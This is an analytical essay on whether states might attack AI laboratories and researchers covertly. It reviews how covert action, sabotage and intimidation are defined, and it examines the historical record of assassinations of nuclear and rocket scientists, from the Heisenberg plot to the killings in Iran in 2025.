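# Would Governments Attack AI Researchers? Covert Action against Research Programmes

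## What is covert action against a research programme?

In a covert action, a government tries to produce a visible effect while keeping its own role hidden, or at least deniable. Governments have used covert action to overthrow other governments, arm rebels and sometimes hold back another country's science. *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* (Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, Georgia Tech, 2025) reports nearly 100 instances since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Some strategists now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to shift the balance of power between states as much as the atomic bomb did. If governments come to agree, they may start to view AI laboratories the way they have viewed nuclear ones.

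An intelligence service might tell its government that a rival country's laboratory is about a year away from a technology that would make the rival dominant. The warning could easily be mistaken. *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025) retells the story of Moe Berg, an American agent who attended a lecture by the physicist Werner Heisenberg in Zurich in December 1944 with a pistol and orders to shoot Heisenberg if he hinted that a German bomb was near. Berg did not shoot, and the Allies later learned that Germany was nowhere close to building one.

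A government in this position has several options. It can accept the rival's progress and prepare to live with it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends something close to this for the United States, which is to build resilience instead of trying to win or slow the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most mental work. The government can also negotiate, and the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats. Or it can compete, which means weighing the benefit of arriving first against the risk of moving fast. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* focuses on this problem.

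A government can also act against a rival's programme directly, by spying on it, sabotaging it or using violence. Supporters of a deterrence theory called MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) expect rivals to answer any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the theory in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states into outright war. Their question depends on whether forecasts of how much AGI would change are right, which nobody yet knows.

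A government can follow several of these courses at once, negotiating in public while its agencies spy and sabotage. Governments tend to turn to killing late. Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, interprets past plots against scientists as acts of desperation by governments that feared for their country's existence and saw no military or diplomatic solution.

### Espionage, covert action and open force

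An American directive from June 1948 gives a good idea of what counts as covert action. The National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, issued the directive as NSC 10/2, which the Office of the Historian's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* reproduces in part. The directive ordered the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to plan operations so that outsiders would see no American responsibility for them and so that, if one came to light, the government could "plausibly disclaim" it. The permitted activities included propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage and demolition. The directive excluded espionage and armed conflict by recognised military forces. The later phrase "plausible deniability" carries the same idea as "plausibly disclaim".

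Congress later wrote a definition into law. According to DeVine (2022), *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, covert action is activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, with the intention that the American role will be neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged. Because the definition depends on intention, the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 can count as a covert action even though the US government announced it almost at once. William Colby, a former CIA director whom DeVine cites, thought it safe to assume that the American role in a covert action would become public at some point. The Church Committee's *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, from the Senate inquiry of the mid-1970s, defines covert action in a way that fits any country, as activity that furthers the sponsor's foreign policy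 and that the sponsor conceals in order to plausibly deny responsibility.

Officials call an operation clandestine when the act itself is secret. A hidden microphone is clandestine, and it stops being useful once the target finds it. Burning down a laboratory is covert if the government hides its role, even though everyone can see the damage.

American law defines covert action more narrowly than ordinary usage does. In 2018 Congress classed secret military operations in cyberspace as "traditional military activity", which the statute on covert action excludes. An American military unit that secretly disabled a foreign laboratory's computers might therefore not be conducting covert action under American law, though it would be in the ordinary sense of the term, which is the useful one for comparing countries.

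Espionage differs from all this because it takes information and leaves the target working. The *Glossary* of the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research database, notes that a victim of data theft still has the data and has lost only its confidentiality. A successful theft helps a government that fears falling behind a rival's laboratory, because it narrows the gap. But if the government fears what the rival will do with the technology, having a copy doesn't reduce the danger, and only something that stops or slows the rival will help.

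Defenders can find it hard to tell espionage from sabotage. EuRepoC has a category for intruders who gain control of a system but do nothing with it, so that they have access later. A laboratory that discovers such an intruder cannot be sure whether it has found a spy or a saboteur who has not yet acted.

Open military force is at the other end, where the attacker accepts responsibility. In the Georgia Tech article, Jordan and Whitlark treat Israel's June 2025 operation as a break with the past because Israel struck Iran's nuclear facilities, killed a group of its scientists (at least 14, by the count they give), and immediately claimed the killings.

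### Sabotage, intimidation and targeted killing

Sabotage is deliberate damage to equipment, software, supplies or data in order to slow or spoil a programme. Under the United Kingdom's *National Security Act 2023*, a person commits sabotage if they intentionally or recklessly damage an asset for a purpose that they know, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the country's safety or interests, and there is a link to a foreign power. The British government's factsheet on the offence, *Sabotage*, covers deleting or corrupting data as well as physical destruction. It also covers deliberate failures to act, such as a contractor skipping a safety procedure on a foreign power's instructions, and lists data centres among the assets that the offence protects.

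Intimidation aims to make scientists, engineers or suppliers leave a programme without hurting them, or to keep others from joining, through threats or limited violence that serves as a warning. Jordan and Whitlark cite the 1980 bombing of an Italian engineer's home and firm. They report the allegation that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, carried it out to warn Europeans off Iraq's nuclear project; Israel has not publicly admitted it. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, Israel used social media during the June 2025 war to threaten far more Iranian scientists than it had attacked, telling them they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons.

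Philip Alston, then the UN's investigator on unlawful executions, gave a standard definition of targeted killing in a 2010 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He defined it as the intentional and premeditated use of lethal force, by a state or its agents or by an organised armed group in a war, against a specific person whom the attacker does not hold in custody. The definition covers both open and secret killings, so a targeted killing is a covert action only when the government hides its part. Jordan and Whitlark's term, scientist targeting, is wider because it includes kidnapping, injury and threats, but narrower because they coined it for efforts to stop weapons of mass destruction. Applying it to AI researchers is therefore an analogy that requires justification.

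Governments often have others carry out the act. EuRepoC uses the term "cyber proxy" for a hacker or group that causes an incident on someone else's behalf. Proxies range from units that are practically part of the state to groups whose activity the state merely ignores. A proxy lets a government disown the result and can supply skills the government lacks. Criminals are useful in the same way outside computing. They have their own reasons for breaking the law, and those who work for money need not know who is paying. The British factsheet therefore covers agents, "co-optees" and anyone else who works on a foreign state's behalf, as well as intelligence officers. Governments have less control when others carry out the act, because a hired arsonist may choose the wrong building or talk to the police.

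### What an AI programme consists of

Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, lists five inputs that determine how fast AI progresses: compute, data, algorithms, energy and talent. Compute is the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. Data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Algorithms are the methods and code that govern the learning. Energy is the electricity all of this requires, and talent is the people who do the work.

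A laboratory combines these in training. Computers pass the data through the model repeatedly, adjusting its internal numbers slightly each time to improve its output. The final numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who copies them has, in practice, copied the model, though running it still takes compute.

Weights, algorithms and data are information, so a thief can copy them without depriving the owner of them. Destroying information is harder than stealing it, because the owner can restore it from any good copy that survives. If no good copy survives, the owner has to collect the data or train the model again.

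Chips and buildings are hard to steal in quantity, although there is a grey market in advanced chips, which American export controls are meant to keep from rivals. An attacker can destroy chips and buildings like any other equipment, and the owner can replace them with enough money and time. Energy can hardly be stolen at all, but an attacker can interrupt the supply, and the owner can then repair it or buy power elsewhere.

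People fit neither pattern, because a rival can hire them away, and then one side loses what the other gains, which doesn't happen when a file is copied. Rehman advises the United States to preserve its own AI talent, capture foreign talent and target that of its adversaries. By targeting he mostly means visas, salaries and family reunification, but he also writes that if an adversary were clearly taking the lead in AGI, American officials might have to return to methods like the plot against Heisenberg. When a researcher dies, some knowledge is lost, and it is uncertain how much of it colleagues and new recruits can rebuild.

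### How AI laboratories differ from weapons programmes

Most of governments' experience of attacking research comes from nuclear programmes, and AI laboratories are a different sort of target. Frazier contrasts nuclear scientists, who are typically state employees working only on their country's weapons, with AI experts, who mostly work for private companies and divide their time between commercial and defence products. An attack on an AI laboratory would thus usually be an attack on a business whose investors and customers may live in many countries, possibly including the attacker's own.

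These companies also sell what they make, so a foreign intelligence service can learn a good deal about a laboratory's progress by buying a subscription, though it learns little about unreleased models. The Allies had no such source in 1944. Several companies build competing systems, including OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance in China. A state that wanted a bomb generally had one national programme, so a serious setback there held back the whole country. If one AI company stopped work, its competitors would carry on, probably with similar ideas.

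AI researchers also live openly. They publish under their own names, speak at conferences and move between employers, and few have ever thought of themselves as part of a weapons programme.

These contrasts are easy to overstate. Heisenberg was lecturing in a neutral city during the war. Being a private contractor did not protect the Italian firm bombed in 1980. Rehman points out that some of the assassinated Iranian scientists also did work with civilian uses, and he expects governments to regard AI scientists as less off limits as the line between AI's civilian and military applications fades.

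### How strong is an accusation?

The sponsor of a covert action tries to hide its role, so almost every claim about who did what is an accusation. These accusations vary widely in quality, and the cases below fall into four grades.

1. Admitted. The state acknowledges the operation, through someone who speaks for it.
2. Attributed by a court or a government. Judges find a state responsible, or a government formally blames one.
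3. Attributed by journalists or companies. The claim comes from a press investigation, often with unnamed officials as its sources, or from a security firm's technical report.
4. Suspected. People infer a state's hand from its motive or its past conduct, and nobody has published evidence that ties it to the act.

The scale borrows from how researchers classify cyberattacks. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* distinguishes attributions made by the perpetrator, legal authorities, officials speaking publicly, officials leaking to the press and security companies. The tracker notes that legal attributions regularly come with evidence that others can verify, and that official statements usually offer less. A court's finding therefore deserves more weight than a foreign ministry's press release, even though both belong to the second grade. A victim's government also has its own interests in naming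 a culprit. EuRepoC's codebook (2023) groups incidents that only the media have attributed with those that nobody has. That may suit hacking, where specialists can examine the traces, but for assassinations it would discard too much, because the best available account often appears in the press.

Proxies complicate every grade below the first. Technical evidence may show who carried out an attack without showing who ordered it, as EuRepoC notes of hackers for hire. Most of the attributions in EuRepoC's records come within four months of the start of an incident, but some take more than four years, so a case can move up the scale long after the event.

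An accused government may admit the act, deny it or, as is common, stay silent. Israel made no public claim of responsibility for the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the leading figure in Iran's nuclear programme, in November 2020. Rehman writes that its involvement was "in little doubt", and he may well be right, but outsiders' confidence does not amount to an admission by Israel.

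## Which scientists have states attacked, and why?

Anyone counting attacks on scientists has to decide how to treat killings like Fakhrizadeh's, where outsiders feel sure which government was responsible but that government has not publicly claimed it. Two research projects have published counts, and both include doubtful cases. They measure different things, so their totals are hard to compare.

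### How many attacks?

Jordan and Whitlark count nearly 100 instances of scientist targeting from 1944 to 2025, involving scientists who worked on nine national nuclear programmes. In the Georgia Tech article, they attribute the attacks to the United States, Israel, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, and say there may be others. They write that the United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and that people working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran have been the most frequent targets since 1950.

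The nearly 100 instances are not all assassinations. In an earlier talk at NDISC, a centre for security studies at the University of Notre Dame, Whitlark counted 48 killings. If both figures come from the same data, about half of the instances are captures, injuries and threats. The earliest entries date from the end of the Second World War, when the Allies and the Soviet Union raced to seize German scientists. Rehman writes that the United States brought over more than 1,600 specialists under Operation Paperclip, and quotes a historian's estimate that Soviet troops put about 3,000 on trains heading east in one operation. Most of these people had probably never worked on a nuclear weapon, but so many were taken that a total of nearly 100 can hardly be a headcount. One "instance" may cover anything from a threat against one engineer to the seizure of a whole team.

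In *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2024), Doreen Horschig, a political scientist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942. Israel carried out many of them, and eight other states have also attacked nuclear programmes. Assassination is the most common method, followed by airstrikes, sabotage, cyberattacks and, more recently, drones.

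Horschig's dataset in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* includes an attack if a state authorised the use of force against the materials, goods, people or infrastructure of a nuclear weapons programme, and if the operation was covert, had a strategic purpose and used unconventional means. It excludes sanctions and plans that a government considered and dropped, such as the wartime plot against Heisenberg. It includes attacks on states that already have nuclear weapons, such as an attempt by the Russian hacking group Cold River on three American national laboratories in 2022. Horschig says that outsiders don't know whether that attempt succeeded or what the hackers were after. They may only have wanted to steal information, in which case it was espionage and doesn't really belong in a list with assassinations.

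Horschig thinks that attacks are becoming more frequent. She counts fifteen cases in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s. The evidence for a trend is thin, though. She calls the rise slight, and her endnotes give it a p-value of 0.05, which means that if the underlying rate had never changed, chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about one time in twenty. Part of the rise could also come from better reporting, since researchers can probably find a drone strike or a hack in the news more easily than a suspicious death in the 1950s. On the other hand, her data stop in 2023 and so leave out the killings of June 2025.

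Secrecy lowers all such counts. Horschig uses only operations that have come to light in open sources, which leaves out killings that pass for accidents or illnesses and threats that made engineers resign quietly. Targeted governments sometimes keep quiet too, so researchers may never hear of an attack. According to the abstract of the paper that introduces her dataset (Horschig 2024, *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*), other countries' response to an attack depends on whether the victim speaks up, and has mostly gone no further than verbal condemnation.

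Misattribution pushes the counts up. In the updated reprint of his 2012 article, Tobey (2020) lists an Iranian physicist, Ardeshire Hassanpour, who reportedly died of gas poisoning in 2007, but notes that this may have been an industrial accident. Horschig's cases include two Iranian scientists who fell ill and died in 2022. She calls these "alleged" assassinations in Lawfare, but omits "alleged" at one point in her longer essay. Outsiders can also blame the wrong government. In *Assassination as Non-Proliferation*, the historian of nuclear weapons Alex Wellerstein (2012) thought the killings in Iran looked very much like the work of Mossad, but added that anyone hoping to wreck relations between Washington and Tehran would want them to look that way. He offered this as speculation, and there is no evidence for it.

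The count also depends on who qualifies as a nuclear scientist. Wellerstein, who excluded rocket engineers and makers of conventional bombs, could not think of a certain case of a state killing a nuclear scientist during the Cold War. Jordan and Whitlark list Egypt among the nuclear programmes, but the best-known attacks on people working for Egypt targeted Germans building rockets. Much of the remaining gap between Wellerstein's total and Whitlark's 48 comes from Iran, where ten scientists died in attacks between 2007 and the war of June 2025.

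Without the suspected Israeli attacks, Horschig's data contain far fewer attacks. She concludes that most states do not turn to force when diplomacy fails to stop a rival's programme. That is a fair reading of the existing record, though journalists and historians have probably also investigated Israel's operations more than any other state's. Whitlark remarked in her talk that 48 killings is a small number if killing scientists works and a large one if it doesn't. These numbers do not explain why a government would try it, so individual decisions are more useful for that question.

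### The plan to kill Heisenberg

The plot against Heisenberg began with his fellow physicists. In the autumn of 1942, Victor Weisskopf discussed the danger of a German atomic bomb with Hans Bethe, a colleague on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Weisskopf then wrote to Robert Oppenheimer, who had just taken charge of the project's theoretical work, that kidnapping Heisenberg in Switzerland would be by far the best thing to do. Tobey, who takes the story from Thomas Powers's book *Heisenberg's War*, writes that American and British officials ignored the idea at first.

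The Americans returned to the idea of kidnapping the German physicist Werner Heisenberg because of a sketch. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought it with him when he escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943. Heisenberg had given it to him two years earlier, and Bohr thought it showed a weapon, though it most likely showed a reactor. That December, on a train to New Mexico, Bohr persuaded General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, that the sketch was evidence of a German bomb programme. Oppenheimer formally assured Groves that it did not show a workable weapon, but Groves decided he had to act anyway. By February 1944 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime forerunner of the CIA, was drawing up kidnapping plans. One plan called for Heisenberg and his captor to parachute into the Mediterranean and meet a submarine. The planners intended to kill Heisenberg if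 the Germans were about to recapture him.

The OSS dropped its schemes to kidnap Heisenberg but was still willing to kill him. When it learned in November 1944 that he would lecture in Zurich the next month, it sent Moe Berg, an OSS officer and retired baseball catcher, with a conditional order to shoot him. Apparently Berg alone was to decide whether to shoot.

By then there was good reason to think that Germany was not close to a bomb. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Baseball Player-Turned-Spy Who Went Undercover*, intelligence from the Alsos mission, the Allied unit that investigated German science, suggested in 1944 that the programme posed little danger. Berg had interviewed Italian physicists that year, and according to the Nuclear Museum they thought a German bomb would take at least a decade, if anyone was working on one. Bethe said in 1993 that the kidnapping idea may have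 made some sense when he and Weisskopf suggested it, but made none by 1944, because the Americans knew fairly well that little was going on in Germany.

The Americans sent an armed man anyway because Heisenberg was still at large, and Oppenheimer had written that year that Heisenberg's position in German physics was "essentially unique". Several people on the Manhattan Project had studied with Heisenberg. Tobey suspects this worsened their judgement, because they tended to assume that a physicist of his stature must be at the centre of a serious programme.

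Accounts differ on why Berg did not shoot Heisenberg. According to the CIA's short biography *Moe Berg*, Heisenberg let slip during the lecture that Germany would lose the war and was not close to a bomb. Tobey, following Powers, writes that Berg heard nothing alarming at the lecture, and that a remark about Germany's coming defeat at a dinner later that week apparently settled the matter. Rehman places the gloomy remarks on a walk through the streets after the lecture. A reviewer of Powers's book in the Los Angeles Times (1993) wrote only that Berg "possibly" held back because he had heard nothing to persuade him. Berg's biographer Nicholas Dawidoff, cited in Smithsonian magazine, points out that Berg's German was rusty and that he had no training in physics. Dawidoff thinks Berg probably watched the faces of the scientists around him and wasn't disturbed because none of them seemed to be.

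Berg's conclusion was correct, but his evidence for it was poor. A physicist who was close to building a bomb would have had good reason to keep quiet about it at a public lecture in a neutral country, so Berg could learn very little from Heisenberg's silence. An ambiguous or misunderstood remark could also have led Berg to shoot a man whose death would have made no difference to the war.

### The rocket engineers in Egypt

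Unlike the Heisenberg plan, Israel's campaign against German engineers in Egypt led to violence. The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic* describes how three German rocket specialists moved to Egypt in late 1961 and recruited about 35 experienced scientists and technicians from Germany. The Egyptians gave the recruits luxurious quarters and huge salaries. A colleague, Heinz Krug, stayed in Germany and ran the group's European front company. In August 1962 Isser Harel, the head of Mossad, brought Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion a copy of a document from the Egyptian intelligence service's mail.

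Killing, threats and diplomacy followed. Krug died in 1962. In *Israel's Secret Wars*, which Tobey cites, Ian Black and Benny Morris write that Mossad assassinated him and tried to kill Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert who had worked on Germany's wartime V-2 rocket. The Publishers Weekly review of *Operation Damocles*, a book by the historian Roger Howard, mentions letter bombs, break-ins and appeals to West German officials to warn the engineers off. Israel did not claim the attacks at the time.

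A count of attacks can easily include the same one twice. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* lists an ambush in Switzerland in February 1963, which Kleinwächter escaped, and then a shooting in the West German town of Lörrach, aimed at an unnamed professor who was researching electronics for Egypt. These may well be two reports of one attack, because Lörrach is next to the Swiss border and the two men had the same job.

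The campaign collapsed in early 1963, when Swiss police arrested two Mossad agents, an Israeli named Joseph Ben-Gal and an Austrian named Otto Joklik. The two had threatened the daughter of Paul Goercke, one of the programme's leaders. Ben-Gal said that he worked for Israel's education ministry. Joklik, who had earlier worked for the Egyptians, testified at the trial that he had left after learning that Egypt had acquired large amounts of strontium-90 and cobalt-60. These substances could contaminate a city but cannot produce a nuclear explosion. According to CovertAction Magazine, a publication hostile to Western intelligence services, the affair became public in March 1963 and the claims caused hysteria in Israel.

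Some Israeli officials thought the claims were nonsense. Meir Amit, who would soon succeed Harel at Mossad, called Joklik a charlatan. Harel believed Amit was playing down a serious danger, and resigned. The scandal also threatened Israel's efforts to improve relations with West Germany, and Ben-Gurion halted the operation.

The engineers eventually left Egypt. According to the journalist Ronen Bergman, whose account the Jewish Virtual Library follows, Israel told the West German government about the rocket factory, the Germans offered the scientists jobs at home, and nearly all of them accepted, "perhaps in fear for their lives". Egypt then gave up the project. Nobody can now separate the effect of the job offers from that of the threats, since a colleague's death may well have made a modest salary in Germany more attractive. But threats alone had not made the engineers leave, and Israel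 could have asked for the job offers without killing anyone.

Egypt's programme was also unusually easy to hurt in this way. It depended on a few dozen foreigners who had come for the money, and their own government was friendly to Israel and could outbid the Egyptians. A programme staffed by a country's own citizens doesn't have this weakness.

### Iraq and its European suppliers

Iraq also depended on foreigners, though mostly as suppliers. On 14 June 1980 someone beat Yahya El-Meshad, the head of Iraq's nuclear programme, to death in a Paris hotel room. The police never identified the killer. Wellerstein thought a beating did not sound much like Mossad, but admitted he was no expert on the service. This killing ranks only as suspected on the scale from the previous section, and Israel has not admitted any part in it.

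The same year, the home of the Italian engineer Mario Fiorelli and his firm, SNIA Techint, were bombed, allegedly by Mossad as a warning to other Europeans. Frightening suppliers can affect more people than killing a chief scientist, because companies in several countries may reconsider their contracts.

If Israel was behind both attacks, it was not satisfied with the results. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, the reactor at the centre of the Iraqi project. Horschig argues that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme until the raid prompted it to start one, and that inefficient technology and domestic problems then slowed the programme more than the attack did. If she is right, El-Meshad was not running a weapons programme when he died, though Iraq might have used the reactor for one later.

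The last of the Iraqi cases is even less clear. Gerald Bull, a Canadian expert on long-range artillery, was shot dead outside his Brussels flat in 1990. The authorities ruled out robbery because he still had $20,000 in his pocket, but they excluded no other motive. He had reportedly advised both Iran and Iraq, which were enemies, and this could have alarmed several governments.

### Were these acts of desperation?

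Tobey argued in 2012 that such plots are acts of desperation, and his full article sets out the conditions under which a prudent government might resort to one. It would want solid evidence that a hostile state had a secret weapons programme. The conflict would have to be so serious that the programme threatened the attacking country's existence despite attempts at deterrence, and diplomacy would have to offer no credible way out. The government must also believe that time is short and that slowing the programme matters more than knowing about it, since killings drive a programme further into secrecy.

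Nuclear weapons programmes employ hundreds of key people, so killing a few can at best delay the work, and it invites retaliation. Ordinarily, that would not be worth doing. But once leaders see the consequences of doing nothing as infinitely bad, almost any action looks better than none, and doubts about the intelligence stop mattering to them.

Tobey is less clear about military force. He describes the killings as a sign that a government lacks viable diplomatic or military alternatives, but his conclusion requires only that every option short of military operations has failed. He also says that a deniable killing may seem less provocative than an air raid. If a government could bomb the laboratory but shoots a scientist because that is cheaper and less conspicuous, it is choosing among options rather than acting out of desperation.

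The Heisenberg plan fits Tobey's argument best, unsurprisingly, since he built much of his case on it. The Allies were at war, so diplomacy and sanctions were irrelevant. They had bombed German scientific sites but could not tell what they had destroyed or whether they had found them all. They also feared that Germany would build the bomb first. But the fit is loose even here, because the evidence that the programme was near success was never solid, and the fear made far more sense in 1942 than in December 1944, when the order to shoot was in force. A country fighting a total war also doesn't have to be desperate to want an enemy's leading weapons scientist dead.

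Egypt fits badly. Harel was plainly frightened, and a rocket programme run by Germans who had worked for Hitler would have frightened many Israelis less than twenty years after the war. But Israel was also using diplomacy at the same time as the letter bombs, and diplomacy seems to have worked at least as well. It is also hard to call the state desperate when Amit dismissed the most alarming evidence and the prime minister called off the campaign. It may have been mostly Harel and the people around him who were desperate.

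If Israel was responsible for the 1980 attacks on Iraq's nuclear programme, it had a military option and used it a year later. Iraq could still fit Tobey's thesis, since Israeli leaders may not have thought in 1980 that a raid would succeed. The thesis is hard to refute because it is about what governments perceive, and the people who order such killings rarely explain themselves. Tobey concedes that nobody can know for certain what the sponsors of the attacks in Iran were thinking, and he infers their desperation from the fact that they acted.

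Horschig offers an explanation that assumes less. She calls such attacks a third option, which states use when diplomacy isn't working and war seems unwise, and she notes that they can also be used alongside coercive diplomacy to buy time. On that view, a government may sabotage, threaten and kill for years while it negotiates, without thinking it has run out of choices. The Egyptian and Iraqi cases look more like this than like a last resort. Tobey's thesis also covers only killing. A government can threaten an engineer or bomb an empty office at much lower risk than killing someone, and the victors of 1945 captured scientists for a different reason, to use their skills and to keep the other side from getting them.

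Tobey's claim that a government has to be seriously frightened before it attacks scientists has better support. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that states are more likely to attack a nuclear programme when they think its owner might use the weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and that they accept serious consequences to do so. The study covered attacks on programmes in general, so it supports the claim about killing individuals only indirectly.

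These fears were not always well founded, though. Groves acted on a sketch that his best theorist had told him did not show a bomb. Powers wrote of the Heisenberg affair that strange things can seem reasonable to "men who know only enough to fear the worst". Joklik's story alarmed a whole country, but a senior intelligence officer thought he had made it up. The weapon El-Meshad was suspected of working on may not yet have existed even as a project. Tobey's own argument implies that such mistakes will happen, because a government that regards the danger as infinite will not wait for better evidence.

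Fear alone does not explain these attacks either, because many frightened governments have not attacked scientists. Attacks on nuclear facilities are also uncommon. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts just over a dozen cases since 1941 of someone targeting facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. In the 1960s President Nasser of Egypt threatened several times to attack Israel's nuclear sites. Horschig describes the threats as empty and thinks Nasser made them hoping the United States would restrain Israel.

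The clearest examples are the Cold War superpowers, each of which could have destroyed the other. During the war, Groves gave bodyguards to about half a dozen of his leading scientists. In 1951 the US Atomic Energy Commission worried that Soviet agents might kidnap or kill American physicists attending conferences in Europe, and it began to review such trips in advance. When Bohr invited nearly two dozen people with high-level nuclear clearance to a meeting in Copenhagen, officials decided that if too many of them, or the most important ones, tried to go, they would ask the State Department to stop them. Wellerstein doubts that officials ever made that request, and he knows of no case in which the Soviet Union carried out such an attack.

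## Did killing scientists slow Iran's nuclear programme?

Iran is the best test there is of whether killing scientists holds back a programme. Its scientists have been attacked over a longer period than any other country's. The killings began in 2010, or in 2007 if Hassanpour's death was not an accident, and were still going on in 2026. For most of that time, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, counted Iran's centrifuges and measured its uranium. The test is still not a very good one, because other governments were also imposing sanctions, negotiating, sabotaging equipment and eventually dropping bombs.

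Before June 2025 the killings had no visible effect on the figures that inspectors collected. The much larger attacks since then have probably deprived Iran of experience that it will struggle to replace, but nobody has shown how much delay this loss causes.

### Deniable killings, 2007 to 2020

Attacks killed four scientists between 2010 and 2012: Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari in 2010, Darioush Rezaie in 2011 and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan in January 2012. Physics Today's *Three national newspapers spotlight killings of Iranian nuclear scientists* cites a New York Times count of five since 2007, which presumably includes Hassanpour. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad blamed the United States and Israel for Shahriari's death, according to The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace. After Roshan was killed, Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, denied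 any American role. Israel has rarely confirmed its part in such operations, as TRT World's *Magnet bombs to missiles* (2025) notes.

On the day Shahriari died, a separate attack injured Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, a specialist in separating isotopes. The following year Iran put him in charge of its Atomic Energy Organization, which he ran until 2013. The attack didn't frighten him out of the programme, and it may have helped his career.

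Mohsen Fakhrizadeh mattered more than any of the other scientists killed. He had run the Amad Plan, a secret effort to design a nuclear weapon, which Iran scaled down and dispersed in 2003. He then founded SPND, a defence research organisation that Western governments accuse of continuing the weapons work. Iran denies that it ever had a weapons programme. Attackers killed Fakhrizadeh on 27 November 2020. Iran blamed Israel, which did not publicly claim responsibility. An editor's note on the reprint of Tobey's article cited a Washington Post report that the death would have little effect on Iran's current programme.

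Jordan and Whitlark count ten deaths before the war of June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American nonproliferation group, counts six, most likely the five counted by newspapers plus Fakhrizadeh. Jordan and Whitlark's article does not name the ten, so it is hard to say who the other four are. They may include the two alleged assassinations of 2022 that Horschig mentions.

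### Eleven, fourteen or nineteen dead in June 2025?

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the first reports that day gave at least six scientists killed. The next day the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on Iran, named nine in *The 9 Iranian Nuclear Scientists Israel Has Eliminated* (2025). *How Israel Is Targetting Key Iranian Nuclear Scientists* (2025), an article by Jordan and Whitlark that NDTV carried on 20 June, gave at least 14. On 15 July the Institute for Science and International Security counted 19.

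Comparing the names resolves most of the disagreement. The Israeli army published a list of eleven scientists, which includes all nine of FDD's plus Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber and Asghar Hashemitabar. The other eight in the institute's total came from Iranian media, and the institute found no evidence linking any of them to the weapons programme. One was the wife of a scientist on the army's list. Another was a young AI specialist who died after a building across from his home exploded, and who may not have been a target. In one case the institute couldn't determine whether the dead person was a scholar of international relations or an engineer with a similar name.

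The figure of 19 counts people whom at least one source reported as dead scientists. Press coverage soon dropped that qualification. The Washington Free Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'* said that Israel had assassinated 19 senior nuclear scientists. Eleven is the best figure for the people Israel meant to kill, though it comes from the Israeli army, which killed them. The figure of 14 probably mixes the two groups, but Jordan and Whitlark name only two of the dead, so nobody can check it against the lists. The Telegraph later reported more than 30, which matches none of these lists.

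Early war reports are often wrong about who was killed, too. FDD relayed Israel's claim to have killed Ali Shamkhani, a senior adviser to Iran's supreme leader. According to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026), he was badly wounded but later reappeared, and died in an airstrike in February 2026.

### Why Israel stopped hiding

The earlier attacks attributed to Israel killed one or two people at a time. The institute calls them disruptive in the short term but manageable, since Iran had months or years to find a successor. In June 2025, Iran lost eleven experienced people during a twelve-day war. The same campaign damaged the laboratories where they had worked and destroyed a copy of the Amad Plan archive. Their successors would have had fewer colleagues to ask, less equipment and possibly no documents.

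Israel openly claimed responsibility for the killings. In the Georgia Tech article, Jordan and Whitlark quote the Israeli army calling the attacks "a significant blow" to Iran's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Israel had little reason to deny the killings when its aircraft were openly bombing Iran. Admitting them also made it easier to threaten the surviving scientists.

The timing had a lot to do with opportunity. Jordan and Whitlark point out that Israel had weakened Hamas and Hezbollah, armed groups that Iran supports, and destroyed Iranian air defences, while the Syrian government allied to Iran had fallen. Iran was therefore less able to retaliate. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence, said at a conference in July 2026 that the campaign had exploited a strategic opportunity and that Iran had not been about to launch a bomb.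 Avner Vilan, a former senior Israeli security official, disagreed and thought Iran had come "too close for comfort". Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026) reports the exchange. If Citrinowicz is right, the largest killing of scientists on record doesn't fit Tobey's argument that governments kill scientists when they are desperate.

### The war of 2026

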